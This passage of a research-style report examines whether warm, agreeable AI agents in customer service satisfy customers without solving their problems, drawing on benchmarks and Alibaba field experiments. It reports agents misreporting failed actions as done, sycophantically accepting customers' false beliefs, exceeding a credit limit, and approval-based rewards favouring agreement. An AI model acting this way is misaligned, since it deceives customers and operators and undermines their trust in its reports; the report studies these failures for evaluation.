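The cold control has the opposite weakness. Direct, concise replies are good practice for short factual questions, so cold training may have made up for some of the general damage. The gains of up to 13 points suggest that cold training itself improved the models. A fair comparison would train the same large models on warm, cold and original replies, which neither team did.

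Shi's own results with system prompts count against the claim that distribution shift explains the entire loss of accuracy, because a prompt involves no retraining. When the researchers gave Llama the Oxford team's warm instructions, its score fell from 74% to 58% on misconceptions and from 43% to 22% on medical reasoning. Its mathematics score rose from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt helped it organize its work. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 73% to 62% on trivia, but that test requires an exact match and may mark a chatty correct answer wrong.

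The two teams also measured sycophancy differently. The Oxford researchers asked factual questions with wrong answers added to the prompts. Shi's team asked opinion questions about philosophy, politics and language research, and counted how often the model chose the view that matched the user's profile. Their three models already chose the matching view 94% to 96% of the time before any retraining, so warmth could hardly increase the rate.

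The dispute is mainly about plain questions, where ordinary side effects of retraining may explain much of the loss in accuracy. Shi's experiments don't refute the finding that warm models agree more with factual mistakes, and the honesty scores give it some support.

### Warmth and firmness in newer models

Most of the models in these experiments date from 2024 or 2025. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in conversations where a simulated user pressed for a particular answer over five messages. An LLM judge scored sycophancy separately from coldness, such as ignoring a worry the user had mentioned. With an ordinary prompt, the models were sycophantic in 26% to 64% of the scenarios, which the researchers had designed to provoke sycophancy. Of the failures the judge cited, 94% came after the first reply.

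| Model and prompt | Sycophantic | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, ordinary | 64% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, accuracy first | 7% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra, ordinary | 27% | 1% |
| GPT-6 Astra, accuracy first | 3% | 15% |

A third prompt asked for warmth and firmness together. It reduced sycophancy to 25% for Gemini and 8% for GPT-6 Astra, and coldness stayed at or below its original level. Pulipaka and colleagues tuned this prompt to their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere, but it shows that a model can disagree with someone and acknowledge their feelings in the same reply. Shi's team got a similar result when they told GPT-4o-mini to put accuracy before tone. The model kept its trivia score and did slightly better than before on misconceptions.

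The best current models rarely accept a false correction when they can check the answer. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) gave models correct solutions to engineering problems along with a student's claim that the work was wrong. GPT-6 Astra confirmed the correct work in 96.5% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 in 92.5%, but Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 80% and GPT-5.6 Luna in 76%. A company that picks a cheaper model for its chats may therefore get one that more readily agrees with customers who are wrong.

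Questions of judgment are harder. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested 102 models on 30 decisions, using messages in which the user leaned one way or the other. Every model gave more arguments for the option the user favored than against it, and this tendency hasn't changed consistently since 2024.

### How training on approval rewards agreement

A company can make a model more agreeable without asking for warmth. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several replies, a scoring system rates them, and training makes replies like the higher-rated ones more likely. The score usually combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct and whether users like it.

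In a simplified, invented case, a customer insists that she has 60 days to return a coat, but the limit is 30. Let the total score be

R = w_c × C + w_a × A,

where C is correctness, A is the customer's approval and the two weights are set by the company. A reply that corrects her gets C = 1 and A = 0.3. A reply that agrees with her gets C = 0 and A = 0.9. Agreement wins as soon as the weight on approval is more than 1.67 times the weight on correctness. If the checker misses the error half the time, the agreeable reply averages C = 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.83. Training would then favor the wrong answer even though the company gave correctness the greater weight.

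In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

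Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off. But the automated tests generally looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. None of the tests required for launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much emphasis on short-term feedback.

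This is the company's own explanation, and it had changed several things at once, so the case doesn't prove that the ratings caused the problem. It does show that the company approved a model after seeing favorable user feedback, then soon decided the model wasn't fit to keep. A business that trains its agent on satisfaction scores takes a similar risk, and satisfaction poorly predicts success in simulated service tests.

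Rewarding empathy directly can also make a model less accurate. When Shi's team trained a small Qwen model mainly on an empathy score, its empathy rating rose from 3.59 to 3.92 out of 5, while its trivia and honesty scores each fell by about 6 points. The team ran this experiment only once and didn't train a comparison model on a different reward.

### Which service errors these results predict

None of these tests is a customer service task, so any prediction about service agents is an inference. The models had no customer account to check, refund policy to apply or payment system to use. Performance in other fields may also not carry over to customer service. *PersonaChatBench* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models in several fields, and MiniMax M3 came first in health consultations but last in customer service.

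The best-supported prediction is that a warmer agent will more often agree with a customer's mistaken reading of a rule. The customer with the coat might write, "I'm within the 60 days, so I just need a label." Her message contains a false belief, as some of the Oxford questions did. A sycophantic agent would agree and send the label, and the warehouse would later reject the coat. She would probably rate the chat well, because she got the answer she expected. Some false promises of this kind end in legal disputes.

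The effect on a company's averages could be small. Suppose customers express a mistaken belief about policy in 5% of a shop's 10,000 monthly chats. If the Oxford figure of 11 percentage points applied to those 500 chats, the shop would give 55 more wrong answers a month. Few managers would notice that in a satisfaction score, especially if most of the 55 customers were pleased at the time.

Sad customers may be more likely than angry ones to get wrong answers. An agent might tell someone cancelling a trip after a death in the family that the airline will surely waive the fee, when its policy doesn't allow that. The Oxford results give no reason to expect extra errors with angry customers, who probably make up a larger share of complaints. Shi's team found a different problem with emotional messages. Their original Llama model sometimes suggested crisis support instead of answering a distressed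 medical question. A service agent could similarly console a customer without ever addressing the refund.

Some errors will probably appear only after the customer pushes back. An agent may state the 30-day limit correctly, then invent an exception when she objects for the third time. It may also express so much sympathy that she doesn't realize it has refused her request. Agents with access to a company's systems could do more damage. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* that coding agents sometimes undid correct work after a false complaint.

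Clear rules may prevent much of this. Wang (2026), in *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment*, had nine current models estimate figures in a company's accounts. The company's finance chief then called each estimate too high without offering evidence. None of the models gave way significantly, and Wang notes that auditing standards are explicit on this point. The finance chief is much like a customer who wants a refund without a receipt. An agent with a clear 30-day rule may hold firm in the same way, but may be easier to sway where the policy says "at our discretion".

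There is weaker evidence that a warmer service agent would get fees and deadlines wrong. The trivia and medical tests relied on what the models remembered, whereas a service agent can look up the current policy. The warm models also kept most of their accuracy at arithmetic, so there is little reason to expect them to miscalculate a refund. The experiments didn't test whether warmth makes an agent more likely to announce a refund it never sent, because none of the warm models was asked to issue one.

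## Simulated service tests that compare satisfaction with verified success

In some simulated service tests, the agent has to actually issue the refund and a program checks whether it did, so researchers can compare each conversation's rating with its verified outcome. In the most direct comparison, three people rated 150 conversations, and their satisfaction did not predict whether the agent had succeeded. In a test of web tasks, ratings from simulated users predicted success weakly, and did so better after the users had seen what the agent actually did. These tests show that people can be satisfied with a conversation that left the problem unsolved, but they don't show that a friendly tone is the reason, because none of them varied the agent's warmth.

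### From a customer's request to a checked database

In *GAUGE*, Amazon researchers Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) examined a shortcut that developers use to choose between agents. One language model plays the customers, another grades the transcripts, and the developers deploy the agent with the better grades. The researchers tested this method on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, because a program can check the outcome of each task.

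In one retail task, a customer named Yusuf Rossi asks how many T-shirt options the shop has and wants every T-shirt in his pending orders changed to a purple, small, V-neck, polyester one. The model that plays Rossi receives his details and his reason for contacting the shop. It is instructed to write one message at a time, reveal information gradually and invent nothing.

The shop's policy requires the agent to confirm Rossi's identity, find his orders and get his explicit consent before using its tools to make the changes. When the model playing Rossi judges that his goal has been met, it writes a marker that ends the conversation.

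As in τ-bench, a program then checks the final database. For airline tasks, it also checks whether the agent told the customer the required facts, and no language model is involved in the scoring. For retail tasks, a language model checks some additional statements, but this check changed the result in only 4.5% of the cases where it applied.

In Rossi's conversation, the agent reported, "Both modifications have been completed successfully." It had made 12 of the 13 correct tool calls but failed the task because one pending order never changed. The human raters gave the conversation 5.5 out of 7. The average conversation in the study had 31 messages and 8.6 tool calls, so a single missing change is easy to overlook.

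Researchers can also give the simulated customer a personality without changing the facts of the request. Bodhwani and colleagues used six personalities, including an impatient customer, a distracted one and a skeptical negotiator who presses for exceptions. On retail tasks, the average success rate of 12 versions of an agent fell from 47% with the standard customer to 27% with these six. A company that tests its agent only on cooperative customers will therefore overestimate how often it succeeds.

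### Ratings that carry no information about success

The main part of the study covered 25 agent configurations, built from models by six companies, and about 3,700 transcripts. A separate set used 12 versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers deliberately weakened four of them by limiting the length of their messages or conversations. The 150 conversations that people rated apparently came from this second set.

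Three raters read each conversation without knowing which version had produced it or whether it had succeeded. They saw only the messages a customer would have seen. Their instructions were to rate the feeling of being served, with a warning that an agent can "feel great yet not actually solve your problem". The raters agreed closely.

They were satisfied with 40 of the 150 conversations, rating each at least 5 out of 7. Of those 40, 23 had failed. In total, 86 conversations had failed, so 63 of the other 110 had failed.

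| Panel's view | Failed | Succeeded | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 23 | 17 | 57.5% |
| Not satisfied | 63 | 47 | 57.3% |
| All conversations | 86 | 64 | 57.3% |

Overall, 57.3% of the conversations failed. The failure rate was 57.5% when the panel was satisfied and 57.3% when it was not, so knowing whether the panel was satisfied would not help a manager predict whether a conversation had failed.

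The same result follows from Bayes' rule, which gives the odds of failure after a satisfied rating:

odds after = odds before × P(satisfied | failed) / P(satisfied | succeeded).

The panel was satisfied with 23 of the 86 failures (26.7%) and 17 of the 64 successes (26.6%). The ratio of these two shares is 1.01, so knowing that the panel was satisfied barely changes the odds that a case was a failure.

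Collecting more ratings helps only if satisfaction is at least weakly related to success. Suppose 20 of the 40 satisfying conversations had failed (50%) and 66 of the other 110 (60%). The manager would learn little from one rating, but an average over thousands of customers could still show which of two agents solved more problems.

With only 40 satisfying conversations, chance could move the 57.5% by about 15 points in either direction, so the table can't rule out a weak relation. The correlation between satisfaction and success across the full range of ratings is better evidence. It was −0.147, so satisfaction was very slightly higher when the agent had failed. The approximate 95% interval, from −0.30 to 0.01, nearly rules out a useful positive relation in this sample.

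However, the researchers chose the conversations to cover different kinds of cases and included agents they had broken on purpose, so the 57% failure rate isn't an estimate of how often service agents fail. The relation between ratings and success could also be different in an ordinary mix of chats.

The panel also scored respect and tone, which is the closest the study came to measuring warmth. Of the conversations that scored at least 5 out of 7 for respect, 63.6% had failed, and the correlation between respect and success was too small to distinguish from zero. Respect didn't guarantee satisfaction either, as the average score was 5.26 for respect but only 3.88 for satisfaction.

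One of the crippled agents could take only six steps before the software cut the conversation off, so it never completed a task. The panel gave its conversations an average of 4.64, the second-highest score among the 12 versions. The other three crippled agents had tight limits on message length, which could cut a reply off partway, and they averaged between 2.69 and 3.12. Raters apparently penalized faults they could see and found little to object to in a conversation that was courteous and sensible until it stopped.

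Each version had only about a dozen rated conversations, so its exact rank means little. A live customer would notice that the agent had gone silent, and would probably be less forgiving than someone reading a transcript. The missing change to Rossi's order is a better example of what could fool a customer, because there is no sign of it in the conversation.

### Judging the talk and judging the outcome

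Bodhwani and colleagues also had language models grade the transcripts in two ways. A talk-only judge played an ordinary shopper and rated how the conversation felt, based on the spoken messages without the tool calls or the task. A full-record judge played an operations supervisor, received all three, and prioritized policy compliance and solving the task over efficiency and manners. The table gives the results for the main set of 25 agents, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

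| | Talk-only judge | Full-record judge |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate among conversations scored 5 or more out of 7 | 32.7% | 20.0% |
| Failure rate among all conversations | 40.2% | 40.2% |
| Chance that a random success outscores a random failure | 49% | 73% |

The full-record judge cut the failure rate in half, but one in five of the conversations it accepted had still failed. It wrongly gave the agent in Rossi's conversation 7 out of 7, even though it had the record of tool calls.

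The talk-only judge was no better than chance at telling successes from failures, so the researchers group it with the human panel. But the conversations it liked failed somewhat less often than average. The same was true in a smaller retail experiment with the crippled agents, where 52.9% of the conversations that satisfied the talk-only judge had failed, against 68% of all conversations. The researchers compare the 52.9% with a target of 20% and conclude that satisfaction is misleading, but the lower-than-average failure rate shows that the ratings carried a little information. "Uninformative" therefore describes the human panel's ratings better than the talk-only judge's.

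The panel's 57.5% also shouldn't be compared with the full-record judge's 20.0%, because they come from different conversations. On the panel's 150 conversations, 47.6% of those the full-record judge accepted had failed, which is only slightly better than the panel's result.

One judge rated satisfaction, while the other saw the tool calls and rated whether the agent had done its job, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from seeing the tool calls. Asking a more practical question doesn't seem to be enough on its own, since 63.3% of the conversations that the panel rated as helpful had failed. A company that uses LLM judges to monitor live chats has to decide both what to ask them and what to show them.

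### Comparing agents instead of conversations

A judge that often misjudges single conversations can still rank agents well, because many of its errors cancel out over the roughly 150 conversations each agent had. The full-record judge ranked the 25 agents in nearly the same order as their verified success rates, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match). Four of the agents show how the two kinds of judging differ.

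| Agent | Tasks solved | Full-record score (1–7) | Talk-only score (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87% | 5.00 | 5.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 5.62 | 5.56 |
| Qwen3-32B | 37% | 2.54 | 5.60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 2.18 | 2.71 |

Qwen3-32B matched GPT-5.4 on conversation quality but solved half as many tasks. Llama solved about as many tasks as Qwen, but its conversation quality was far worse. A company that chose its agent by conversation quality could have picked Qwen over GPT-5.4.

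The full-record judge was reliable only when the agents differed widely. It rated the worse agent higher in 0.9% of pairs when their success rates were at least 10 points apart, but in 31% when they were closer. Averaging the scores of four different judges didn't reduce this error, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Judge scores are least reliable for comparing two prompts for the same strong model, which developers often need to do.

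Some errors also favor particular agents. Claude Opus 4.8 scored Claude agents about three quarters of a point higher, relative to other agents, than GPT-5.5 did. Using a judge from another company would at least expose this kind of bias.

Developers can also check, at no cost, whether each conversation reached a normal end. This check was good at detecting the crippled agents, but in the main set, 96.5% of the failed conversations ended normally, as Rossi's did.

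### When a failed test is not an unsolved problem

A program can mark a conversation as failed even though the customer got what they wanted. For example, if the agent changes a basic economy ticket against policy, the final database is wrong but the passenger is happy. The outcome is then enough to explain the high rating, without friendly tone or false promises. Some of the satisfied but failed conversations in the Amazon study could be like this, especially since one of the simulated customers pushed for waivers and exceptions.

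Bodhwani and colleagues don't divide the failures by type, so the share of each type is unknown. Their service examples are Rossi's missing change and an airline booking that didn't match the passenger's request. The second passenger wrote "That's everything I needed", and the talk-only judge gave the conversation 7 out of 7. In both cases the customer lost out without knowing it. Researchers could sort the remaining failures by finding the tasks where the agent should have refused a change and checking whether the database contains that change. Until someone does, 57.5% is an upper limit on the share of satisfying conversations in that sample that left the customer's problem unsolved.

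Strict tests also penalize agents for what they do after solving a problem. In one task from Deng and colleagues, a company had to reinstate a customer's service and then close the case. Seventeen of the 20 models wrongly transferred the customer to a manager instead, including some that had already reinstated the service correctly. In those cases, the transfer wastes an employee's time, but the customer has the service back.

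The customer service test used 132 tasks and scored two things separately. The task score measured whether the agent reached the outcome that policy required. The needs score, assigned by an LLM judge, measured whether the agent helped customers in the way they had said they wanted. The needs score captures something customers care about apart from the result, though it isn't a satisfaction rating.

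The task and needs scores could differ widely. Customers who doubted themselves had the highest average task score of any group, 78.7 out of 100, and the lowest needs score, 37.1. They wanted the agent to check a fact against their account or order, and agents often completed the request without doing so. Such a customer might have a correct refund on the way and still be worried about it. A company that looked only at ratings could wrongly conclude that the agent had failed to solve the problem.

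Agents with similar needs scores also had very different task scores. GLM 5.3 scored 73.5 for needs and 56.3 for tasks, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 72.1 for needs and 85.8 for tasks. Both are current models, so the gap between handling customers well and solving their problems isn't limited to older or weaker systems.

The customer's manner also affected the outcome. On the same tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 94.7% of conversations with self-doubting customers and 72.0% of those with customers who asked for reasons. Across the models, requests for reasons sometimes led agents to escalate needlessly. In other conversations, the customer left before the agent had completed a required action.

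### What happens when users check

Real customers eventually see the outcome when they look at their bank statement or open the parcel. *PersonaCUABench* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) included a similar moment in a test of agents that operate a web browser. Nine current models did 74 tasks for simulated users. The tasks were not customer service, but 36 required an action, such as ordering food or booking a stay, that a program could check on a copy of a real website.

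After the agent finished, the simulated user read its report, rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 and said whether the task was done. If the task should have changed something on the website, the user then saw what had actually changed and answered again. Users first judged 56% of 800 failed attempts to be done. After the check, they judged 27% to be done, and their average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39.

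Some of these users were right to be satisfied. They had added a condition, such as seeing a draft before the agent sent anything, and the agent correctly stopped there. The program marked this as a failure because the original task required the agent to send it. Li and colleagues identified such cases among 343 attempts that scored worse than the same task in its original wording.

| What the agent did | Attempts | Satisfaction before and after the check | Judged done before and after |
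|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped where the user had asked | 138 | 3.69, then 1.86 | 62%, then 7% |
| Failed and misreported the outcome | 75 | 3.47, then 2.63 | 55%, then 33% |
| Failed and reported it accurately | 130 | 3.13, then 2.31 | 41%, then 24% |

The steep fall in the first row is misleading. The model playing the user still had its original instructions, so it gave a lower rating when it learned that the agent hadn't sent a message, even though it had asked the agent to hold that message back. The other two rows are better evidence. Users were more satisfied after a failure when the agent misreported it, and satisfaction fell in both groups after the check. This resembles the earlier double-charge case, except that the customer learns the refund is missing before the survey closes.

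The researchers didn't control which reports were false, so the difference of 0.34 points between those two groups may have other causes. How often agents misreport also depends on the model. When actions of this kind failed or partly failed, Claude Opus 5.5 misreported the result in 6% of cases, GPT-6 Astra in 14% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. A company could considerably reduce the number of satisfied customers with unresolved problems by choosing an agent that reports failures accurately.

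Ratings did help somewhat to distinguish successful actions from failed ones in this test. In a random pair of one successful and one failed action, the successful one had the better rating 62% of the time, and 76% after the check. The figure for the Amazon panel was 44%. Much of the difference may be because the simulated users knew exactly what they had wanted, while the panel had instructions to rate a feeling.

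Success didn't guarantee satisfaction either. Users gave the top rating to only 62.7% of fully successful attempts, and a 3 or lower to 25.9%.

Simulated users are an imperfect substitute for people. After seeing the website, they still judged a third of the misreported failures to be done. When two people rated some of the attempts, each matched the simulated user's score exactly only about 37% of the time, but came within one point nearly 80% of the time. The direction of the change after the check is therefore more trustworthy than its size.

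### Complaints settled with credit

An agent can also end a complaint by offering the customer credit. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, October 2026) used 2,500 complaint scenarios based on real exchanges between customers and companies on X. The simulated customer knew the whole story and revealed it gradually, depending on what the agent said. The agent had a partial record of the case and could offer up to $200 in goodwill credit, on top of any refund or compensation that was due. The conversation ended when the customer accepted how the agent handled the complaint or gave up.

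An LLM judge then scored three kinds of fairness from 1 to 5: how the agent treated the customer, how it handled the process, and whether the remedy suited the harm. The table shows results for four of the seven models on retail complaints.

| Agent | Customer accepted | Average fairness (1–5) | Average goodwill offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 3.73 | $26.70 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94% | 3.30 | $41.90 |
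| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 86% | 3.68 | $25.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82% | 2.67 | $11.00 |

Customers accepted Qwen's handling more often than DeepSeek's, but the judge scored Qwen lower on all three kinds of fairness. This shows that customers who stop complaining haven't necessarily had good service. Qwen also offered about 60% more credit, which may explain the higher acceptance, but the comparison doesn't prove it, and Llama got 82% of customers to accept while offering very little credit.

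Agents often offered credit before they understood the complaint. In 92% of sampled conversations, Qwen made its first offer in its opening reply, when it had gathered about 19% of the relevant facts. Ng and colleagues describe conversations that stayed polite and cooperative while the agent learned little and made little progress.

In one example, a hotel guest had to change rooms at 1 a.m. because staff couldn't turn off the shower. The guest wanted to know why. DeepSeek-V4-Pro offered a $169 refund and a $100 credit and wrote "I'm glad we could make this right", but didn't answer the question. The guest thanked the agent but still wished for more explanation. Many companies would count this complaint as resolved, and the financial part of it may have been.

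Another conversation shows an agent offering more than its rules allowed. A traveler had paid $399 for an airport lounge membership that didn't cover her trip. Qwen offered $50, then $200, then $300, which was over its limit, and finally went back to $200. The traveler left to dispute the charge with her bank. Going over the limit only made her angrier, though in other cases it might well earn an agent a good rating. In the same study, aggressive customers could also push agents into conceding too much.

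All seven models scored higher for the remedy than for how they treated the customer, which is evidence against the idea that agents are friendly but useless. Agents given the full story at the start showed more empathy and scored higher on all three measures of fairness. Knowing more about the problem apparently helped them respond more kindly and more usefully.

However, this test has no company database, so the judge cannot check whether the hotel guest's refund was issued and can assess only the fairness of what the agent promised. Several of the models, such as Llama 3.3, are also well behind current ones.

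### How a test could isolate warmth

The Amazon researchers changed the model, the customer's personality and the technical limits, but not the agent's tone. The agents that sounded best may have been warmer, clearer or more fluent. To isolate warmth, researchers could write a warm and a plain version of conversations like Rossi's, keeping the false report in both. They could then ask different raters how satisfied they were and whether they thought the order had changed.

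Testing the same pairs of conversations with true reports would show whether warmth raises ratings as much when the agent has succeeded as when it has failed. If it does, warmth would lift every agent's score without making failures harder to detect. The panelists in this experiment would still have nothing at stake, because they aren't waiting for the purple T-shirt themselves. Companies can learn more from customers who rate their own chats and may have to come back when the order is wrong.

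## Field experiments in live customer service

Several companies have tested AI on real customers by giving it to some service workers before others. In two experiments at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, customer ratings fell when an AI agent handled chats itself and rose when AI suggested replies to human workers, but the share of customers who came back with the same problem stayed roughly level in both. In two older experiments, AI suggestions made customers sound happier, but it is less clear that workers solved a larger share of their problems. All four experiments varied the use of AI rather than its tone, so they can show that ratings and resolution don't always change together, but not that warmth is the reason.

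### Taobao's AI agent

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly chose 302 of 647 customer service workers at Taobao, its shopping site, to supervise an LLM agent it had developed that May. The other 345 handled all their chats themselves. The agent took only standardized problems and followed the same written procedures as the workers. Workers could take over a chat when software alerted them or when they judged it necessary.

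Wang and colleagues analyzed 680,676 chats from that month, including two weeks before the agent started work. Customers rated 17% of them, giving an average score of 3.57 out of 5. After 43% of the chats, the customer came back about the same problem within seven days.

For each measure, the researchers subtracted the change among workers without the agent from the change among workers with it over the same dates. This removes the effect of events common to both groups, such as a sale.

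| Type of chat | Effect on rating (1–5) | Effect on repeat contact |
|---|---|---|
| Suited to the AI | −0.412 | +2.3 points (not significant) |
| Not suited to the AI, handled by workers | +0.091 | +0.2 points (not significant) |
| All chats | +0.055 (not significant) | +0.3 points (not significant) |

In chats suited to the AI, ratings fell and repeat contact did not change significantly. If a friendly agent hid unsolved problems, ratings would instead hold steady or rise while more customers came back. A Taobao manager who relied on ratings would have concluded that the agent solved far fewer problems than the workers did, but repeat contact suggests the difference was small.

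A manager who looked only at the average rating for all chats would not have noticed a problem. The agent handled only about 11,500 chats, and the workers who supervised it got slightly better ratings on their other chats, perhaps because they switched away from those customers less often.

The agent may still have left a few more problems unsolved. The 95% interval for the change in repeat contact runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 5.2. When the researchers repeated the analysis by hour instead of by day, they found a statistically significant rise of 2.5 points. This evidence is much weaker than the evidence that ratings fell.

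### Chats that the AI finished alone

To see where ratings fell, the researchers sorted the agent's chats by whether and why a worker took over. They matched each chat with one that a worker in the other group had handled from start to finish, using 12 features that included the type of problem, the worker's past performance, and how upset and urgent the customer's first message sounded.

| What happened | AI chats | Length | Repeat contact | Rating |
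|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 3,874 | 48% shorter | −0.6 points (not significant) | −0.858 |
| Software flagged a problem beyond the AI's abilities | 4,879 | 21% longer | +0.4 points (not significant) | −0.007 (not significant) |
| The worker chose to step in | 1,362 | 10% longer | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.524 |
| Software flagged a frustrated customer | 954 | 50% longer | +6.0 points | −0.928 |

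The paper gives some different figures for length, such as 64.6% shorter in the first row, because it treats differences in logarithms as percentages.

When the AI finished a conversation alone, its ratings were 0.858 points lower than the workers' on a five-point scale, roughly as if one customer in five had given a 1 instead of a 5. These conversations account for about two thirds of the total drop in ratings, judging by their share of the agent's chats. About as many customers came back after them as after conversations with workers.

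Wang and colleagues conclude that the lower ratings probably reflect the AI's communication style, since the AI seemed to resolve problems as often as the workers did. That is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. The researchers didn't vary the agent's style, and they scored empathy only in the workers' messages after a handover. Customers might have disliked the brevity of the chats or the standard answers. Some may have rated the agent lower because they realized it was software.

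The four groups also weren't random, because Alibaba randomized the workers but each chat's group depended on how the conversation went. The AI finished a chat alone only when nothing had prompted the software or the worker to intervene. The matched chats with workers started out much the same, but some of them probably became difficult later. This gives the AI an easier set of chats, so it should have had fewer repeat contacts if it solved problems as well as the workers did. Since the rates were similar, the AI may have been somewhat less effective.

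The agent could also sound quite warm. In an example from the paper, a customer who had paid 653 complained of getting back only 598. The AI replied, "Dear, I'm deeply sorry for the problem you have met." It then said the refund had gone through and there was no issue. A worker took over, found that the customer's refund request had left out a service fee, and returned the rest of the money. The AI's apology would have been little use to the customer if the chat had ended before the worker took over.

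One example doesn't show how the agent usually wrote. The agent also dates from mid-2024 and worked within fixed procedures, so customers may rate current agents quite differently.

### Handovers after customers became frustrated

When the software called in a worker because the customer sounded frustrated, ratings were 0.928 points lower than in similar chats with workers, and repeat contact was 6 points higher. In these cases, the lower ratings accurately reflected more unresolved problems.

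The alerts tended to come late in the conversation, when the customer was already quite negative. Workers then put in less effort than after an alert about a technical problem. They sent an average of 8.9 messages instead of 10.0, offered less specific solutions, and took the initiative in 44% of chats instead of 58%. But an LLM judge scored their empathy about the same in both situations, 1.71 and 1.73 out of 3. Customers evidently didn't give good ratings just because the worker sounded sympathetic.

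The researchers suggest that workers try less hard when they think they can no longer save the conversation, and they recommend handing over sooner. The results for workers who stepped in on their own judgment give this recommendation some support. Those workers usually took over earlier, and their chats had an estimated repeat contact rate 3.2 points lower than comparable chats without AI. Ratings were still about half a point lower, so even customers whose problems the worker solved may have resented the start of the chat.

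However, the late handover may not have caused the bad outcome. Customers often become frustrated because their problem is hard to solve, and an earlier handover wouldn't necessarily make it easier. The researchers matched chats on how upset the customer was at the start, which can't account for difficulties discovered later. To test the value of early handovers, Alibaba would have to randomly vary when the software raises an alert.

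### AI suggestions for Alibaba's workers

Alibaba ran another experiment at Taobao earlier in 2024, from January 23 to February 19. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant built on the company's Qwen models. Near the start of a chat, it suggested two messages, a diagnosis of the problem and a proposed solution, which workers could send with one click, edit or ignore. The company randomly gave the assistant to 2,895 of 5,940 workers, all with less than a year in the job. Those who had it used its suggestions in about 22% of their chats.

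| Measure | Effect of having the assistant |
|---|---|
| Time to identify the problem | 7.9% shorter |
| Length of chat | 1.1% shorter |
| Average rating (1–5) | +0.042 |
| Ratings of 1 or 2 | −1.2 points, from 35% |
| Repeat contact within three days | No change, give or take 0.4 points |

Speed and ratings improved, but repeat contact did not change. The researchers estimate that using the suggestions in every chat would raise ratings by 0.184 points, still without reducing repeat contact. They attribute this to the assistant helping workers communicate without giving them new powers. For example, if Alibaba's procedures rule out a refund, the worker can explain that sooner but still can't issue one.

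These results come closer to supporting the idea that a better conversation can raise ratings without solving more problems. But they don't show that the assistant made customers with unsolved problems more satisfied, since the increase may have come entirely from customers whose problems the workers solved. Alibaba has ratings and repeat contacts for the same chats, so it could count how many customers gave a 4 or 5 and then contacted customer service again, but the published averages don't include that count.

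The experiment didn't measure warmth, so it doesn't show that warmth raised the ratings either. Workers with the assistant replied faster and sent more messages per customer message. Their customers wrote less, uploaded fewer pictures and sent more short replies such as "okay" and "thank you". Sentiment software might score some of those replies as positive.

The researchers also divided workers into five groups by their ratings before the experiment. They report large gains for the lowest-rated workers and losses for the highest-rated. The third column of this table shows how much ratings changed between the two periods for workers with the assistant, without a comparison group.

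| Rating before the experiment | Estimated effect on rating | Simple change in rating | Estimated effect on repeat contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | +0.81 | +0.80 | 0.0 points |
| Second fifth | +0.19 | +0.26 | −0.1 points |
| Middle fifth | +0.08 | +0.14 | −0.2 points |
| Fourth fifth | −0.02 | +0.03 | −0.3 points |
| Highest fifth | −0.28 | −0.16 | +0.9 points |

Among the highest-rated workers, ratings fell and repeat contact rose, and this rise was the only statistically significant change in repeat contact. Ni and colleagues think the assistant disrupted good workers' routines. These workers spent more time in other chats and replied more slowly, and more of their customers came back within ten minutes.

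This pattern may be misleading, because workers with unusually low ratings one month tend to do better the next, and those with unusually high ratings tend to slip, with or without AI. Comparing each group with similarly rated workers who lacked the assistant would remove this effect. But the model in the paper's tables seems to adjust only for changes over time that all workers shared, and its estimates are close to the simple before-and-after changes. Much of the apparent gain for weak workers and loss for strong ones could have happened without the assistant. The average results for all workers don't have this problem.

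### What repeat contact can miss

Both Alibaba experiments used repeat contact to judge whether problems were resolved, and neither checked whether customers received the right refund. This measure covers even customers who never answer a survey, and it also seems to reflect service quality. Ni and colleagues found that, in chats from before the assistant was introduced, customers gave lower ratings and came back more often when the worker had spent longer away in other conversations.

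But the repeat contact rate depends on customers' habits as well as on their problems:

R = u × p + (1 − u) × q,

where u is the share of problems left unsolved, p is the chance that a customer with an unsolved problem comes back, and q is the chance that a customer comes back even though the problem is solved. The last group might include people who want to know when their refund will arrive.

Suppose workers leave 40% of customers with unsolved problems, and 85% of those customers contact the company again, as do 10% of the others. The repeat contact rate is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.10, or 40%. Now suppose an AI agent leaves 50% of customers with unsolved problems, but only 70% of them try again, along with 10% of the others. The rate is 0.50 × 0.70 + 0.50 × 0.10, which is also 40%, even though the agent has failed ten more customers in every hundred.

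Randomization doesn't solve this problem, because the AI itself may affect whether people come back. A customer who has had a useless chat may decide that another would waste their time. On Taobao, they might write to the seller instead, or accept the loss. The low ratings for chats that the AI finished alone are as consistent with customers giving up as with customers disliking its style. Conversely, customers who had a pleasant chat may feel more comfortable trying again, which would make a good agent look worse.

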